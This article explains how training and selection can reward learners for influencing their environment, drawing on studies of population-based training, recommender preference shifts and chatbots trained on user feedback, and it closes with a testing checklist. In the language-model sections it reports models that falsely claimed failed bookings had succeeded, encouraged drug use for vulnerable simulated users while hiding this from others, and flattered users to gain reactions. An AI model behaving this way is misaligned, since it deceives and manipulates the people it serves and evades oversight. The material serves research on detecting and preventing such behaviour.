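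Population-based training failed even with T = 1, so the failure must have another cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation correlates with high rewards. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, and selection copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy gets 1/2, but the original gets −1/2 because it defected in the previous round. One round later both defectors get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0, so selection starts to replace the defectors.

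The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning without selection, using a discount factor of zero and epsilon-greedy exploration (ε = 0.1). In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

For example, suppose the learner mostly cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then mostly defects for 1,000, making the other move 5% of the time. Within each period, defecting gives 0.5 more reward on average. But most cooperative moves come from the first period, when rewards are high, and most defections from the second. Over all 2,000 rounds, cooperating averages about −0.10 and defecting about −0.41. Q-learning pools its data in this way, so it can value the action with the lower immediate reward as highly as the other.

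This failure depended on how the learners started. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, ten learners mostly cooperated. All of them started from a cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, Q-learning always ended up defecting. The result is good evidence that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary Q-learning would fail.

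### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender put an article at the top of the page, the type of user who saw it became more interested in its topic. Users also returned more often if they liked the top article. The audience would therefore drift under any recommender, and they tested whether selection made the drift worse.

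In an experiment with 20 trials, groups of 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks with or without population-based training. This training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift however they are trained, so it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused less drift than the others at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at the task before it can exploit its influence. A test on a weak early version could therefore miss the problem. The simulation is crude, and Krueger and colleagues report the same general pattern only when the audience starts out evenly mixed and its make-up changes faster than individual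 tastes.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator still gives up 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating therefore raises a rival's reward, so selection no longer favours cooperation. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from what it did there.

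Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training. It was less reliable with only ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

In the recommender simulation, moving recommenders between copies of the environment had little effect on drift under population-based training, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies becoming different over time. They start with identical users, but football fans may come to like politics in one copy and cookery in another, so a recommender that changes copies at every step faces a different task each time. The method would also be difficult to use on a live site, which would need many separate audiences that don't influence one another.

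### Predicting how a recommender will change people

A designer can also estimate a recommender's influence before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on logged choices to infer what users currently prefer and predict what they will pick next. They then simulated users interacting with a new recommender step by step and recorded how the users' preferences changed.

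To judge those movements, they scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at that moment, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with a random recommender. The table gives total scores in a simulation where the true preferences are known.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
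|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two scores added to its reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender raised engagement by 31% over the short-term one, but it gave users nothing of value as judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two scores to the reward largely prevented this but lowered engagement somewhat. The good scores in the last row are partly expected, since the recommender was trained to raise them.

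The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, because users with certain tastes chose more predictably. It therefore can't show how often real recommenders manipulate users. Errors in the learned model of users made the unpenalised long-term recommender look safer than it was. Its score by initial preferences was 1.28 with the learned model, compared with −0.08 with the true one, though the penalised recommender still scored higher with the learned model.

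### Why a short horizon isn't enough

Making a learner short-sighted removes some, but not all, of its incentives to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. The learner gets a reward of −100 for showing him the first one and 100 for each later one. If it plans over only one step, it does better to leave him alone, but if it plans over three or more, it gains by converting him.

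Clickbait has the opposite pattern. Like the news site's sensational piece, it earns more at first but less in total, here because readers lose trust in the recommendations. A learner with a short horizon therefore has an incentive to show it, and a longer horizon removes that incentive.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can influence the rating of a single reply, so it can be rewarded for manipulation even over a short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with existing safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges. In one task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations,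 it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users would reward it.

The model learned to give harmful replies even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded them. It recognised these users from details about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) often did not detect the problem.

The remedies helped only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy task even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the booking task, removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, but training was unstable in those runs, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

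These users were language models, and some had been designed to reward bad advice. Evidence from real users shows milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about one reply in 1,000. In a live test, giving this goal a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight made the model add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they say goodbye, so the model had learned to imitate goodbyes to get more hearts.

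*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar bias towards flattery at the end of conversations. Its developers used predicted user reactions only as additional scores for ranking sampled replies and did not train on them directly. This weakens the pressure towards flattery, but a model trained on the highest-ranked replies can still learn whatever users reward.

A company's release decisions can act as another round of selection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and which the company began withdrawing three days later. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said a new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers thought the model seemed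 slightly off, but the company launched it because it did well with users in A/B tests. Choosing the version that users like best has the same weakness as population-based training, since it can favour a model for its effect on the people who rate it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for replies that might weaken users' own judgement, such as confirming delusions of persecution or writing personal messages for users to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential to weaken their judgement. This correlation doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, but it is a good reason not to use ratings as the only reward.

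Research in 2026 also found that a language model can be made to change how it explores, and so influence the results of its training.

### Which preference changes are legitimate

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that training a recommender on feedback from real users reduces the risk of it exploiting errors in a reward model, because the feedback directly reflects users' preferences. In its live test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. *Recommended Selves* (2026) disputes that such feedback directly reflects preferences. Someone may watch a video because it is eye-catching without preferring videos of that kind, and behaviour is a poor guide to which desires people want to have. Using real feedback avoids the reward model's errors, but longer watch time can't show whether the recommender served people's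 tastes or changed them.

Asking people whether they approve of a change doesn't settle the matter either, because the change may have made them approve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences may change.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Approval at the end | ignores all earlier objections |
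| Approval by initial preferences | can lock in views that people would have outgrown |
| Approval by the preferences people would have had without the system | can't help them improve on those preferences |
| Approval at each moment, with preferences evolving as they would have without the system | may leave the system little to do |
| Approval of the next step only | still allows clickbait |
| Approval by one chosen set of preferences | somebody has to choose the set |
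| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences a person could come to have | often permits only inaction |

Relying on initial preferences can fail even when nobody wants to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

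They also argue that the mathematics alone can't always separate good influence from bad. Bob's rewards of −100 and 100 could equally describe someone who dreads exercise until he gets fit and then loves it. The two problems are formally identical, but many people would approve of pushing someone to exercise and object to pushing Bob towards conspiracy theories.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total change in a person's preferences and the change in any single step, measured against a baseline policy. Such limits are useful when people can't agree on which changes are good, because they at least slow down mistakes. But they depend on the baseline, and they restrict a good teacher as much as a manipulator. It seems better to set tight limits on changes users didn't ask for and looser limits on changes they chose, as in a language course.

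### Testing a training set-up

The tests should cover the whole set-up, including any selection that happens outside the learner.

1. List everything that selects between models, such as hyperparameter searches, the choice of saved version and A/B tests before release. For each, note what it measures and over how long.
2. Write down which changes in users or data are unwanted, and compared with what baseline.
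3. Run the prediction test and the prisoner's dilemma with the same algorithm, selection interval and population size as the real system, then vary the interval and population. Use at least 20 random seeds. If a set-up fails in a third of runs, five runs have a 13% chance of missing the problem, while 20 runs have a 0.03% chance.
4. Repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no immediate cost to cooperating. A short-sighted learner should then be indifferent, so a consistent preference for cooperation reveals a weaker incentive that the original test could miss.
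5. Train one learner with simulated users who can change and another with users who can't. Then run both with changeable users and compare the drift they cause at equal accuracy. Extra drift from the first learner suggests that it has learned to exploit its influence.
6. Include small groups of vulnerable users in the simulation, and read the model's replies to each group separately. If 2% of users are vulnerable and 80% of them get harmful replies, only 1.6% of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 45% chance of seeing none of them.
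7. Release the system to a random group of users and keep a comparison group on the old version. From time to time, offer both groups the same fixed set of choices, and don't train on the answers. A growing difference between the groups is evidence of induced change, even if engagement looks healthy.

If a set-up fails, the designer should first try removing or changing the selection step that caused the failure. Context swapping is worth trying only if the copies of the environment stay similar. A designer who later changes the selection interval, the population size or the feedback signal should run the tests again, because any of these changes can reveal a hidden incentive.
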